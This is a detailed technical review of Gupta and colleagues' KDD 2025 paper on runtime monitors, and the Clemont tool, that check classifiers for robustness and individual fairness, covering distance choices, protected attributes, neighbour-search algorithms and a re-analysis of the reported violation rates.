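# Runtime Monitoring of Robustness and Individual Fairness: The Work of Kaushik Mallik and Co-authors

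## What the monitor checks and how to specify it

Runtime monitoring is a software engineering technique in which one program, the monitor, watches another as it runs and reports behaviour that breaks a stated rule. Engineers have long used monitors to keep embedded systems safe. More recently, researchers have applied them to classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories, such as loan applicants into approved and refused, or photographs by the kind of object they show.

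*Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness* presents monitors that check whether similar inputs get similar outputs. Its authors are Ashutosh Gupta of IIT Bombay, Thomas Henzinger and Konstantin Kueffner of the Institute of Science and Technology Austria, Kaushik Mallik of the IMDEA Software Institute in Madrid, and David Pape of the University of Salzburg. They published it in August 2025 at KDD, a data-mining conference, together with a tool named Clemont. Henzinger, Kueffner and Mallik had earlier worked on monitors for group fairness, which compares how groups, such as men and women, fare under a classifier. A group-fairness monitor can keep a few running statistics and discard the individual decisions, but Clemont has to keep every decision (an input and its output) because any of them may resemble the next one.

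### Input-output robustness

The authors' name for the rule is input-output robustness. Let D be the classifier and D(x) its output for the input x. Whoever runs the monitor supplies a distance d_in between inputs, a distance d_out between outputs, and two positive thresholds, ε and δ. The classifier is robust for a pair of inputs x and x′ if

d_in(x, x′) ≤ ε ⟹ d_out(D(x), D(x′)) ≤ δ

The formula requires inputs within ε of each other to get outputs within δ of each other, and places no constraint on inputs further apart than ε. It refers only to inputs and outputs, so a monitor can treat the classifier as a black box.

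Adversarial robustness, semantic robustness and individual fairness all fit this formula, with different distances. Adversarial robustness mostly concerns image classifiers, which should give two images with nearly the same pixel values the same label, even if an attacker chose the small difference. Its distance compares the raw pixel values.

Semantic robustness requires the same label for two images that show the same thing, even if fog or a change of contrast has altered almost every pixel. Because pixel distance cannot identify such pairs, the monitor passes both images through a second model S, which turns each into a shorter list of numbers called an embedding. Images with similar content should have embeddings that are close together, so the monitor uses the distance ‖S(x) − S(x′)‖. The check therefore depends on S. If S puts two pictures of the same dog far apart, the monitor will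 never compare their labels.

Individual fairness is the version for decisions about people. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) introduced the principle that people who are similar with respect to a particular task should get similar classifications. The paper states this precisely as a Lipschitz condition. The classifier assigns each person a probability distribution over outcomes, and the distance between two people's distributions may not exceed the distance between the people.

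The randomness matters because a certain yes and a certain no are at the maximum statistical distance, which is 1. A deterministic classifier could therefore give different answers to two people only if they were at distance 1 or more from each other. The formula with ε and δ replaces this sliding scale with a cut-off, which suits deterministic decisions but is abrupt. With ε at 0.16, the rule applies to a pair at distance 0.15 but not to a pair at 0.17.

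### Local, global and runtime robustness

The formula covers one pair of inputs, so a specification must also state which pairs have to satisfy it. Local robustness covers every possible pair that includes one fixed input, while global robustness covers every possible pair. Both are properties of the classifier that an engineer can try to prove before deployment, but local and global checks of the same classifier can give very different results. In *CertiFair*, Khedr and Shoukry (2022) trained a neural network on the Adult data set, which contains census records used to predict income. With a tolerance of 0.03 on each feature, their verifier certified local fairness at 100% of the training points. When they divided the whole input space into regions and checked all pairs, only 66% of the regions were free of counterexamples.

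Runtime robustness covers only the pairs of inputs that occurred in one run, and there are n(n − 1)/2 such pairs after n decisions. Because it is a property of the run, the same classifier can satisfy it in one run and violate it in another. Once a run contains a violation, later decisions cannot undo it.

The reason to accept the weaker requirement is that global robustness is close to unattainable with firm labels. If an approved applicant and a refused one differ only in numerical features, a series of inputs can connect them in steps no longer than ε. The label flips at some step, and the two inputs on either side of that step violate the formula. Gupta and colleagues note this problem at class boundaries and argue that a classifier may still be acceptable if no such pair appears in use. Still, a run without violations is weaker evidence than a proof of global robustness.

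### The witness set

After each new decision the monitor outputs a witness set: all past decisions whose inputs are close to the current one but whose outputs are not. If the past decisions are (x₁, z₁), …, (xₙ, zₙ) and the new one is (x, z), the witness set is

W = { (xᵢ, zᵢ) : 1 ≤ i ≤ n, d_in(x, xᵢ) ≤ ε and d_out(z, zᵢ) > δ }

The monitor raises an alarm exactly when the set is non-empty. The members of the set are the evidence for the alarm, and a human reviewer can read them case by case.

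Suppose a lender describes each applicant by income, debt and years in the current job, each scaled from 0 to 1. The classifier approved applicants A (0.40, 0.55, 0.20) and B (0.70, 0.50, 0.25), and now refuses applicant C (0.50, 0.45, 0.30). The input distance is L∞, the largest difference in any single feature, and ε is 0.16. The output distance is 0 for equal decisions and 1 for different ones, and δ is 0.5. The last column of the table gives the L2 (straight-line) distance for comparison.

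| Past applicant | Differences from C | L∞ distance | L2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| B | 0.20, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.21 |

A is within 0.16 of C and B is not, so the witness set is {A}. At ε = 0.05, neither is close enough to C, so the set is empty and the monitor does not flag the refusal. At ε = 0.25, both are close enough, so the set is {A, B}.

C earns more than A, owes less and has been in the job longer, which makes the refusal hard to defend. The monitor doesn't take this into account because it uses only the distance between the two applicants, which is symmetric. It would have raised the same alarm had C been slightly worse than A on all three counts, so the reviewer has to notice which applicant was stronger.

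### Features, scaling, distance and thresholds

The example took several choices for granted, starting with which features to include in the distance. Adding a feature never decreases an L∞ or L2 distance, so each extra column can only reduce the number of violations the monitor reports or leave it unchanged. A column irrelevant to the task, such as an application number, can push every pair of applicants beyond ε. Dwork and colleagues define similarity with respect to a task, so a good test for each column is whether it matters to that task.

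Categorical features such as occupation need an encoding that doesn't make different categories look similar. Khedr and Shoukry give each category its own column of zeros and ones, so different occupations are at L∞ distance 1, and with any ε below 1, two people count as similar only if their occupations match. Numbering the occupations and scaling the numbers to the range from 0 to 1 is riskier. With eight or more categories, adjacent ones are at most 1/7 (about 0.14) apart, so a monitor with ε = 0.16 would treat them as similar because of their arbitrary order in the list.

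For numerical features, the meaning of ε depends on the scale. In *Fairify*, Biswas and Rajan (2022) take weekly working hours in the Adult data to range from 1 to 100. If that range is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, a tolerance of 0.16 allows a difference of nearly 16 hours, enough to separate a full-time job from a part-time one. It is usually better to base tolerances on differences that are meaningful to people who know the task. Biswas and Rajan give each feature its own tolerance, such as five years for age. An L∞ monitor can do the same if each feature is divided by its tolerance and ε is set to 1. The scale should also stay fixed during a run, since rescaling after an unusually high income arrives would change the distances between all earlier applicants.

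Errors in the data also matter. Maity (2026), in *A Geometric Theory of Robust Fairness Audits*, studied audits that compare each person with a fixed number of nearest neighbours, and observed that noise, normalisation and missing values can change the verdict on a model even when its predictions stay the same. One of Maity's lemmas also applies to a fixed radius. If each record may be off by up to r, the distance between two records may be off by up to 2r. In the example, B lies 0.04 outside the threshold and A lies 0.06 inside it, so the witness set will not change as long as each record is accurate to better than 0.02.

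The specification also needs a distance. L∞ sets a separate limit for each feature, which makes it easy to explain to an applicant that no feature differed by more than a given amount. Because L∞ does not add differences up, two people who differ by 0.16 on all 15 features of a data set still count as similar at ε = 0.16, although their L2 distance is about 0.62. L2 accumulates small differences, so at the same ε an L2 monitor would report neither A nor B in the table. L2 is a natural choice for embeddings, because a single coordinate has no meaning on which to base a limit. The choice of distance also restricts which search algorithms are available.

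Gupta and colleagues used L∞ for adversarial robustness and individual fairness, and L2 for semantic robustness. Their adversarial threshold was 8/255 for small images, which lets each colour value change by up to 8 on the usual scale of 0 to 255, and 4/255 for the larger ImageNet images. In the embedding they used thresholds of 7.5 and 12.5, which have no everyday unit. A user with a different embedding model would have to find new thresholds, perhaps by measuring the distances between images that people judge to be alike. For fairness they set ε to 0.16 without giving a reason. Khedr and Shoukry tried tolerances from 0.02 to 0.1 when they compared local and global fairness.

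Increasing ε can add to the witness set but never shrink it. If ε is too small, the monitor has almost no applicants to compare, and if it is too large, reviewers get too many pairs of applicants whom any loan officer would be right to treat differently.

If the classifier outputs only labels, any δ strictly between 0 and 1 means "a different label". (Setting δ to 1 is unsafe because the monitor's definition uses "greater than δ", while its restatement as a search problem uses "at least δ".) If the classifier also gives a score, the choice of δ matters, as does the choice between monitoring labels and scores. Suppose the classifier approves everyone above 0.5. If two similar applicants score 0.49 and 0.51, a monitor of labels reports them, but a monitor of scores with δ = 0.1 does not. If they score 0.51 and 0.99, only the monitor of scores reports them. Labels determine whether applicants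 are approved, which is a reason to monitor them. Monitoring scores makes more sense if a later step, such as setting the interest rate, depends on them.

### Who decides which people are similar

If the lender in the example had set ε to 0.05, the monitor would have reported no violation. The party that runs the classifier therefore has an interest in how the monitor measures similarity. Dwork and colleagues anticipated this problem, and their framework does not require anyone to trust the company doing the classifying. They expected a regulator to impose the distance or a civil rights organisation to propose it, and they wanted it to be public and open to continual revision. They also admitted that justifying the availability of such a distance was among the most challenging parts of their approach. *Learning Certified Individually Fair Representations* (Ruoss, Balunović and colleagues,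 2020) similarly separates the roles, with a "data regulator" defining similarity and others processing the data and making the predictions.

Human judgement of particular cases can also help specify the distance. *Providing a Philosophical Critique and Guidance of Fairness Metrics* (2021) calls it sound to impose the distance from outside, but mentions an alternative by Ilvento that uses a human arbiter. In *Monotone Individual Fairness*, Bechavod combines reports of fairness violations from any number of human auditors. People cannot inspect every pair in a long run, so a monitor still needs an explicit distance, but their verdicts on a sample of pairs could help set it.

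Practice lags behind these proposals. Maity notes that task-specific distances are rarely available. Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo (2026), in *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness*, say that choosing a distance generally requires deep domain knowledge, and then use the L2 distance for simplicity. Simplicity is a reasonable justification when comparing methods, but it would be a weak one for a lender to give a refused applicant. At the least, someone other than the lender should approve the features, the scaling and ε before the run begins.

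### Protected attributes

A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as sex or race, that should make no difference to the decision. If it is left in the record like any other feature, the monitor can miss the discrimination it is meant to detect. Suppose the lender's records also contain sex, coded as 0 or 1, and that A is a man and C a woman. Their L∞ distance is now 1 because their codes for sex differ by 1. A therefore drops out of the witness set at ε = 0.16, and at every other ε below 1. At these values, the monitor would never compare a man with a woman.

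Gupta and colleagues adopt a definition of individual fairness from Biswas and Rajan that avoids this. In its basic form, a violation is a pair of people who have the same non-protected attributes, differ in at least one protected attribute and get different outputs. The relaxed form, ε-fairness, lets each non-protected attribute differ by its own small amount. Neither form uses protected attributes to measure similarity. Ruoss and colleagues give a similar rule as an example, in which all categories except race must be equal and numerical features may differ by a set amount.

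A monitor generally needs the relaxed form. A verifier can construct an imaginary twin of the opposite sex for any applicant, but a monitor has only the people who applied, and exact twins among them will be rare.

The KDD paper does not say how the protected attribute enters Clemont's distance. It cites the definition and reports a single L∞ threshold of 0.16 for its three fairness data sets, which are German Credit (31 features), Adult (15) and the criminal-justice data set COMPAS (18), but it does not list the features. Its description of one search algorithm uses gender as an example of an ordinary categorical dimension, which suggests that protected attributes get no special treatment but does not establish this. How the distance treats them strongly affects what an alarm means. If sex is the only protected attribute and enters the distance as 0 or 1, two people of different sexes are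 always further apart than the threshold, so the monitor reports only same-sex pairs. Those are exactly the pairs that Biswas and Rajan's definition does not count.

Anyone who runs Clemont on decisions about people should therefore check the code and their own data preparation, or test the monitor with two records whose inputs differ only in sex and whose outputs are opposite. If the second record produces an empty witness set, the distance calculation includes sex.

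The remedy is to leave the attribute out of the distance but keep it in the stored record. The monitor then reports close pairs regardless of sex, and a reviewer who wants ε-fairness in the strict sense can pick out the pairs that differ in it. Hiding the attribute from the classifier is a separate step, and Khedr and Shoukry warn that it is not enough to remove discrimination, because other features may predict the attribute. Such features can also distort the distance. Even without the sex column, a family-status column with separate values for "husband" and "wife" would again put married men and married women more than ε apart. Dwork and colleagues point out that a suitable distance can cancel these redundant encodings, but someone has to find them in the columns first.

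## How the monitor searches past decisions

A monitor has to compare each new decision with all earlier ones, ideally before the next input arrives. The abstract of Kueffner's ISTA doctoral thesis, *Monitoring Algorithmic Fairness in Sequential Decision Making* (2026), calls doing this efficiently the main challenge in monitoring individual fairness. Gupta and colleagues turn the check into fixed-radius nearest neighbour (FRNN) search, the well-studied problem of finding every stored point within a given distance of a new point.

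### From the witness set to a neighbour search

FRNN search has one condition, a distance of at most ε. The witness set has two, since the inputs must be close and the outputs must differ. Gupta and colleagues fold both into a single distance between decisions:

d((x, z), (x′, z′)) = d_in(x, x′) if d_out(z, z′) ≥ δ, and ∞ otherwise

The distance between two decisions is infinite if their outputs are the same, and otherwise it is the ordinary distance between their inputs. A search for stored decisions within ε of a new one therefore returns only decisions with a different output, and these form the witness set. In the loan example, the distance from the refused applicant C to the approved applicants A and B is the ordinary input distance, while the distance from C to any earlier refused applicant is infinite.

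This distance is not a metric, although the paper calls it one. A metric puts every point at distance 0 from itself, but here a decision is infinitely far from itself because it has the same output as itself. The distance also violates the triangle inequality, because A is 0.10 from C and C is 0.20 from B, yet A and B, both approved, are infinitely far apart. Fast search methods use the geometry of ordinary distances to rule out many points at once. A method that checks every pair can therefore use the combined distance unchanged, but an index (a data structure that avoids checking every pair) needs a workaround.

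One workaround is to index only the inputs, retrieve every close one, and discard those whose outputs match the new one. This works for both labels and scores, but it can waste effort. If the lender has approved 5,000 similar applicants and approves the next one, the monitor retrieves all 5,000 and returns an empty set. The alternative is to keep one index per output label and search only the indexes for the other labels. When the lender refuses an applicant, the monitor then searches only past approvals. With ImageNet's 1,000 categories, though, each search would cover 999 indexes.

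Gupta and colleagues do not say which of these Clemont does. Their pseudocode passes the combined distance to every search method and has no separate step for outputs. Readers who need to predict how much computation Clemont needs on data with many similar, agreeing decisions can check the code.

### Brute force

The simplest search keeps all past decisions in a list and compares the new one with each. With n stored decisions of d features each, this takes about d·n operations. For the last person in the Adult data, which has 48,800 records and 15 features, that comes to 732,000 feature comparisons, which is little work for a modern processor.

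Brute force works with any distance and needs no index, and storing a new decision only requires adding it to the list. Gupta and colleagues use an optimised version from Faiss, Meta's similarity-search library, and note that it can outperform more sophisticated methods when n is small. Brute force becomes slow in long runs because the work per decision grows in proportion to the number of past decisions, so doubling the length of a run quadruples the total work.

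### k-d trees

A k-d tree is an index that repeatedly splits the stored points in two. Each internal node sends the points below a chosen value of one feature down one branch and the rest down the other, until each leaf holds only a few points. A search starts at the top and skips any branch that lies entirely farther than ε from the query point. Applicant C has an income of 0.50, so a search with ε = 0.16 covers incomes from 0.34 to 0.66. If the tree splits income at 0.70, the search can skip everyone above the split, but a split at 0.60 means it has to follow both branches.

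Building the tree takes about d·n log n operations. Gupta and colleagues put the cost of one search at about d·n^(1−1/d) + d·m, where m is the number of neighbours found. If m is close to n, the tree has no advantage over brute force. If m is small, the tree cuts the work by a factor of n^(1/d), which shrinks quickly as features are added:

| Features (d) | n^(1−1/d) at n = 48,800 | Stored decisions needed for a tenfold saving |
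|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 220 | 100 |
| 3 | about 1,300 | 1,000 |
| 15 | about 24,000 | 10^15 |

At 15 features the saving is only about half, and following branches is slower per point than scanning a list. The saving is small because the tree makes too few cuts per feature. Halving 48,800 points until single points remain takes about 16 cuts, so a path through the tree cuts each of the 15 features roughly once. A search that extends ε to both sides of the new applicant will straddle many of those cuts and have to follow both branches. A small colour image has about 3,100 features, and any path through the tree leaves nearly all of them uncut.

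These figures come from a formula that ignores constants and any structure in the data, so they indicate how the search scales but cannot predict its running time. In *Fast and exact fixed-radius neighbor search based on sorting*, Chen and Güttel (2022) say it is widely accepted that no exact method scales better than exhaustive search in high dimensions, though this does not rule out implementations that are much faster in practice.

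### Sorting-based search

Chen and Güttel offer such an implementation, SNN, which uses no tree. It finds the direction along which the stored points vary most (the first principal component), scores each point by its position along that direction, and sorts the points by score. Two points' scores never differ by more than the L2 distance between the points, so SNN can discard every point whose score is more than ε from the new point's. It finds the ends of the remaining block by binary search, in about log n steps, and then computes exact distances within the block.

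The points in the block are stored next to each other in memory, which suits fast matrix routines. Storing half of each point's squared length in advance cuts the arithmetic by about a third. Building the index takes about n log n + n·d² operations. The search radius is the only parameter the user has to tune.

How much computation SNN saves depends on the shape of the data. If the points lie along a line, the block contains only true neighbours. If they spread equally in many directions, points with similar scores can still be far apart, so the block grows, and in the worst case SNN becomes a brute-force search.

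SNN does not support L∞ because it could exclude people who are close under that metric. In the loan example, A and C differ by 0.10 on every feature, which puts them 0.17 apart in L2. If the applicants vary most along the direction in which income and years in the job rise as debt falls, the scores of A and C could differ by the full 0.17. SNN with a cut-off of 0.16 would then exclude A, who belongs in the witness set. Widening the cut-off to ε√d would prevent such errors, but with 15 features the cut-off would be 0.62, which would exclude few people.

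### Periodic re-indexing

k-d trees and SNN both build their index over a fixed set of points, whereas a monitor's history grows with every decision. Rebuilding the index each time would be far too slow. Gupta and colleagues instead divide the history into a long-term memory, which has an index, and a short-term memory, which is a plain list. For each new input, the monitor

1. searches the long-term memory through the index,
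2. searches the short-term memory by brute force,
3. outputs everything found in either,
4. adds the new input to the short-term memory, and
5. once the short-term memory holds τ inputs, moves them all to the long-term memory and rebuilds the index.

Every past decision is always in one of the two memories, so the monitor misses nothing. The choice of τ affects only the speed. A small τ means frequent rebuilding, while a large one means long brute-force searches. Gupta and colleagues express the average cost per input as

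T(τ) = ( f(n + τ) + τ·g(n) + h(1) + h(2) + … + h(τ) ) / τ

where f is the cost of rebuilding the index, g the cost of searching it, and h(i) the cost of a brute-force search through i inputs.

A simplified case shows how to pick τ. Let each rebuild cost a constant F and each comparison in the short-term memory cost c, so that h(i) = c·i. The average cost is then about F/τ + c·τ/2, plus the index search, which does not depend on τ. This is smallest at τ = √(2F/c), where rebuilding and brute force cost the same. With F = 2 seconds and c = 1 microsecond, the best interval is 2,000 inputs:

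| τ | Rebuilding, per input | Brute force, per input | Total before the index search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10 ms | 0.1 ms | 10.1 ms |
| 1,000 | 2 ms | 0.5 ms | 2.5 ms |
| 2,000 | 1 ms | 1 ms | 2 ms |
| 4,000 | 0.5 ms | 2 ms | 2.5 ms |
| 20,000 | 0.1 ms | 10 ms | 10.1 ms |

Setting τ wrong by a factor of two increases this computation by only a quarter, so rough estimates of F and c are enough. But F grows with the history, and the best τ grows with the square root of F. The published algorithm keeps τ fixed, so a user planning a long run should either choose a value that suits the later part of the run or change the code to raise τ as the history grows.

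The average also obscures the delay caused by rebuilding the index. The algorithm rebuilds it after outputting a result, so the next input has to wait, for up to 2 seconds in this example. If more inputs arrive during that wait, a queue forms. Gupta and colleagues leave buffering these inputs to future work.

They also plan to add exact methods that update the index incrementally. One is the BDL-tree, which Yesantharao, Wang and colleagues introduced in *Parallel Batch-Dynamic kd-Trees* (2021). The BDL-tree is a compromise between rebuilding a tree at every update and never rebuilding it, which can leave it lopsided. It keeps a small buffer and a series of k-d trees, each with twice the capacity of the one before. When the buffer is full, its points and those of the smaller trees move into the first empty tree, and the larger trees stay as they are.

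In a run of 10 million decisions with τ = 2,000, periodic re-indexing would process the earliest decisions about 5,000 times. With a buffer of the same size, the doubling scheme would process them at most about 13 times, but each search would have to go through several trees. *Parallel kd-tree with Batch Updates* (2024), by Ziyang Men and colleagues, describes a newer design that keeps the tree only loosely balanced. It reports much faster updates than earlier parallel k-d trees, and searches that are as fast or faster. Having many features remains a difficulty for both designs. Yesantharao and colleagues describe k-d trees as a structure for low-dimensional data, and their largest test set has 321 million points but only three dimensions.

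### Searching with binary decision diagrams

Gupta and colleagues also devised a method that needs no periodic rebuilding. It works only with L∞ and assumes that every numerical feature has a bounded range. It divides each of these ranges into intervals of width ε, which together split the input space into cells. With three features ranging from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.16, there are seven intervals per feature and 343 cells.

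Two inputs in the same cell differ by less than ε on every feature, so they are always close. Inputs two or more intervals apart on any feature are never close. Inputs in adjacent cells may or may not be close. For example, if the feature is age and ε = 1, each cell covers one year. Ages 34.9 and 35.1 lie in adjacent cells and are 0.2 apart, so they are a true match. Ages 34.2 and 35.9 lie in the same two cells but are 1.7 apart, so they are a false match.

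The monitor must find which cells near the new input contain past inputs. With 15 features there are 7^15 cells, nearly 5 trillion, so it cannot keep a table with an entry for each. Instead it uses a binary decision diagram (BDD), a compact graph that represents a yes/no function of many bits. The monitor writes each cell as a string of bits, and the BDD returns yes if the cell contains a past input. A second BDD, built once at the start, takes two cells and returns yes if they are the same or adjacent on every feature. The monitor stores the past decisions for each cell in an ordinary dictionary.

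When a new input arrives, the monitor finds its cell and combines the two BDDs to get the seen cells that are the same or adjacent. There are three possible outcomes:

- If there are no such cells, the witness set is empty. Gupta and colleagues expect this to happen most of the time.
- If the only such cell is the new input's own, every past decision in it is close, and the monitor returns them without computing any distances. Some may have the same output as the new decision, so a check on outputs still has to follow.
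- If an adjacent cell has appeared before, the monitor runs a brute-force search over the decisions in all the matching cells, which removes false matches such as 34.2 and 35.9.

The monitor then adds the new input to the dictionary and its cell to the BDD. The search result is exact because the monitor uses the cells only to narrow down the candidates.

With d features, a cell and its neighbours number up to 3^d, which is 27 for three features but more than 14 million for 15. On the Adult data, a program that looked them up one by one would be slower than brute force. The BDD operations instead handle whole sets of cells at once. In the worst case their running time still grows in proportion to the total number of cells, and the method relies on the heuristics in BDD software to do better.

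During setup, the pseudocode builds the adjacency test by looping over all pairs of cells, which is impossible with 5 trillion cells. Since adjacency depends on each feature separately, a program can instead build a small test for each feature and count two cells as adjacent when they pass every test.

The number of false matches also grows with d. On each feature, a candidate can fall in the same interval or either adjacent one, a span of 3ε, while a true neighbour must lie within ε, a span of 2ε. If the data are spread evenly, the share of candidates that are true matches is about (2/3)^d, or 30% for three features and 0.2% for 15. False matches do little harm when there are few candidates, so the method suits sparse data. A larger ε makes the BDD smaller because there are fewer cells, but it puts more decisions into each cell.

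### Splitting the search by feature

L∞ allows another way to reduce the number of features in each search. Because L∞ limits each feature separately, the monitor can divide the features into groups, search the groups in parallel, and keep only the stored points that every search finds. Each stored point has an identification number, which the monitor uses to match results across searches.

Suppose the new point is p = (0.5, 0.5), ε is 0.1, and one processor handles each feature:

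| Stored point | First feature within 0.1? | Second feature within 0.1? | In the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.52, 0.9) | Yes | No | No |
| (0.9, 0.48) | No | Yes | No |
| (0.45, 0.55) | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The same procedure would give wrong answers with L2. A stored point at (0.58, 0.58) passes both searches, but its straight-line distance from p is 0.11.

Each processor can use a k-d tree or a BDD, and both work better with fewer features. If five processors handle three of Adult's 15 features each, n^(1−1/d) falls from about 24,000 to about 1,300 for each tree, and a BDD cell has at most 26 neighbours instead of 14 million. But a search on fewer features finds more partial matches. If the data were spread evenly from 0 to 1 and ε were 0.16, a search on three features would return about 1,600 of the 48,800 records, and on one feature about 15,600. The monitor has to compare the partial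 matches from all the processors, so beyond some point adding processors makes it slower. Gupta and colleagues recommend using just enough processors to keep the data in each group sparse.

### Approximate search

Every method described so far returns the exact witness set. Approximate methods are faster because they examine only the stored points that are likely to be close to the new one. Locality-sensitive hashing, for example, sorts points into buckets so that similar points are likely to share a bucket. Gupta and colleagues leave these methods to future work and warn that they can produce false alarms and miss violations.

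False alarms are easy to remove because the monitor can compute the exact distance to each point it retrieves. Missed violations are more serious because nothing reveals them, so the absence of alarms would no longer prove that a run was robust. The risk is greatest when the witness set is small. If the search finds each close point with a probability of 95%, independently of the others, it misses the only member of a set of one 5% of the time and all members of a set of three about once in 8,000 searches. In practice the misses may well be correlated, which would make missing all three more likely.

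Chen and Güttel knew of no open-source approximate method that searched within a fixed radius; those available returned a fixed number of nearest points. With a single index, the ten nearest applicants might all have the same outcome as the new one, and the search would miss an eleventh with a different outcome. Keeping one index per label solves this because the monitor can then search for the nearest applicant with a different outcome. If that search is exact, it is enough to decide whether to raise the alarm, though it does not produce the full witness set.

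### Choosing a method

The time between decisions limits how many earlier ones the monitor can search by brute force. If each comparison takes 1 microsecond, the monitor for a lender that decides one application a minute could compare each application with 60 million earlier ones, and would need no index. For a system that makes ten decisions a second, the limit would be 100,000 stored decisions.

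For longer or faster runs, the choice of search method depends on the distance and the number of features. With two or three features, a k-d tree with periodic re-indexing should work well for either distance. With L2 and many features, as in image embeddings, SNN is the better candidate, especially if the data vary mostly in one direction. With L∞ and a moderate number of features, the BDD method is worth trying if the data are sparse, and it avoids pauses to rebuild an index. With L∞ and many features, splitting the search across processors looks most promising. All of these methods return the same witness set, so a user can time several on a sample of past decisions and keep the fastest.

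## What the experiments show about violations, speed and memory

Gupta and colleagues ran Clemont on nine benchmark tasks and measured violations, time and memory. They also timed the search methods in two larger tests, one with a very long run and one that varied the number of features. The larger tests used synthetic outputs, so only the benchmark runs provide evidence about how classifiers behave.

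### The benchmark runs

Six of the nine tasks use images. Their classifiers come from RobustBench, a public benchmark that ranks image classifiers by their accuracy on ordinary and altered images. For each data set, Gupta and colleagues took the best and worst models in the ranking and ran both on a sequence of images, some of which had been deliberately altered. The sequences had 20,000 images for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain small photographs in 10 and 100 categories, and 10,000 for ImageNet. In three tasks an attacker's algorithm had altered the images, and in the other three the alterations were corruptions such as fog and frost.

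The remaining tasks cover individual fairness on German Credit (1,000 records), Adult (48,800) and COMPAS (6,200), with the unaltered records as inputs. The classifiers are small neural networks from Ruoss and colleagues and from Khedr and Shoukry's CertiFair, each in a baseline version and a version trained to be fair.

The image results do not estimate how often violations occur in ordinary use, because the experimenters planted the altered images. Two separate photographs almost never agree to within 8/255 on all 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR image, so without planted copies an adversarial monitor would find almost nothing to compare. Similarly, if a real attacker submits only the altered image, the monitor has no original to compare it with. But it can catch attackers who work by trial and error, because they submit many nearly identical images.

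### Adversarial violations

For the adversarial tasks, the paper reports violation rates for the base and robust models of 0.948 and 0.196 on CIFAR-10, 0.344 and 0.316 on CIFAR-100, and 0.767 and 0.186 on ImageNet. The column heading has a percent sign, but a rate of 0.948% is hard to believe for the base CIFAR-10 model, which had no training against attacks. RobustBench lists that model's accuracy under attack as 0%.

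The reported rates can be checked against RobustBench's own figures. If an attack makes a classifier mislabel an image it had labelled correctly, the original and the altered copy form a violation. The share of such images is the accuracy on ordinary images minus the accuracy under attack. The table compares this difference with the reported rates, using the accuracies on the RobustBench package's page at PyPI, the public index of Python software.

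| Data set and model | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Difference | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, base | 94.78% | 0.00% | 94.8% | 0.948 |
| CIFAR-10, robust | 93.68% | 73.71% | 20.0% | 0.196 |
| CIFAR-100, base | 53.83% | 18.95% | 34.9% | 0.344 |
| CIFAR-100, robust | 75.22% | 42.66% | 32.6% | 0.316 |
| ImageNet, base | 76.52% | 0.00% | 76.5% | 0.767 |
| ImageNet, robust | 77.92% | 58.22% | 19.7% | 0.186 |

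If the reported rates are read as fractions, all six pairs agree to within about one percentage point. The base model's violation rate on CIFAR-10 is therefore almost certainly 94.8%, a hundred times what the heading implies.

The rates also appear to be shares of the altered images, not all inputs. RobustBench normally tests CIFAR models on 10,000 images, so the 20,000 inputs are probably those images plus an altered copy of each. If so, the monitor can raise at most one alarm per pair, when the second image arrives, so the rate over all inputs could not exceed about 50%. For the base model on CIFAR-10, it would be about 47%.

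The robust ImageNet model comes from *MeanSparse* (2024), a method that modifies a network after training to make it harder to attack. Gupta and colleagues do not say which MeanSparse model they used. The table shows the version built on the ConvNeXt-L architecture, and the Swin-L version would give 19.9%. The reported rate of 18.6% is slightly lower than the rate for either version, perhaps because the attack was weaker. On CIFAR-10, RobustBench measured 75.28% accuracy for a MeanSparse model under its standard attack but 73.10% under an attack adapted to MeanSparse.

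On CIFAR-100 the robust model's violation rate is only slightly lower than the base model's, at 31.6% against 34.4%. One reason is that the base model was also trained against attacks, since RobustBench's CIFAR-100 ranking contains no ordinary model. The base model also labels only 54% of ordinary images correctly, which leaves the attack fewer correct labels to change. Going by the accuracies in the table, the attack changes 65% of the base model's correct labels and 43% of the robust model's. Much of this improvement does not show in the violation rate because the rate is not adjusted for accuracy.

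These results are good evidence that the monitor works, because it found about as many violations as the RobustBench benchmark predicts. They add little to what the benchmark had already shown about the classifiers.

### Semantic violations

For the semantic tasks, the monitor compared 384-dimensional embeddings from DINOv2, an image model trained without labels. Gupta and colleagues found that in most cases the violation rate fell as the corruption became more severe. They suspect that a more severe corruption moves the altered image further from the original in the embedding space, until the two are more than ε apart and a difference in labels no longer counts as a violation.

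This explanation is plausible because a violation requires both a close pair and a change of label, and heavier corruption makes close pairs rarer but label changes more common. For example, if light fog leaves 90% of the altered images within ε of their originals and the classifier changes its label for 10% of those, the violation rate is 9%. If heavy fog leaves only 10% within ε and the classifier changes its label for half of those, the rate drops to 5%, although the classifier has become much less reliable.

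According to RobustBench, corrupting the images lowers the ordinary CIFAR-10 model's accuracy from 94.78% to 73.46%, and the best model's from 96.56% to 92.78%. A falling alarm rate therefore does not mean that the classifier is handling corruption well. A user could also record how many past inputs lie within ε of each new one, whatever their labels. If that number falls along with the alarms, the monitor is raising fewer alarms because it has fewer pairs to compare.

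Contrast changes did not follow the trend, and Gupta and colleagues do not explain why. The embedding may be less sensitive to contrast than to other corruptions, which would keep the pairs close while the labels change.

### Fairness violations

The fairness rates are true percentages of all records:

| Data set | Ruoss and colleagues, baseline | Ruoss and colleagues, fair | CertiFair, baseline | CertiFair, fair |
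|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| Adult | 0.1% | 0.0% | 23.2% | 2.5% |
| COMPAS | 1.8% | 0.2% | 55.4% | 40.6% |

Fair training lowered the rate wherever it was not already near zero. For CertiFair's models on Adult, the number of people flagged fell from about 11,300 to about 1,200. With the fair model on COMPAS, about 2,500 of 6,200 people were still flagged, too many for a reviewer to examine one by one.

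The two baselines differ more from each other than most of the fair models differ from their baselines. On Adult, the baseline from Ruoss and colleagues has a violation rate of 0.1%, below the 2.5% of CertiFair's fair model. The paper does not explain this gap, or report the models' accuracy or the share of people who get each outcome. Those figures matter because a classifier that refuses everyone has a violation rate of zero. Without them, a reader can't tell how much of the improvement comes from treating similar people alike and how much from giving nearly everyone the same answer.

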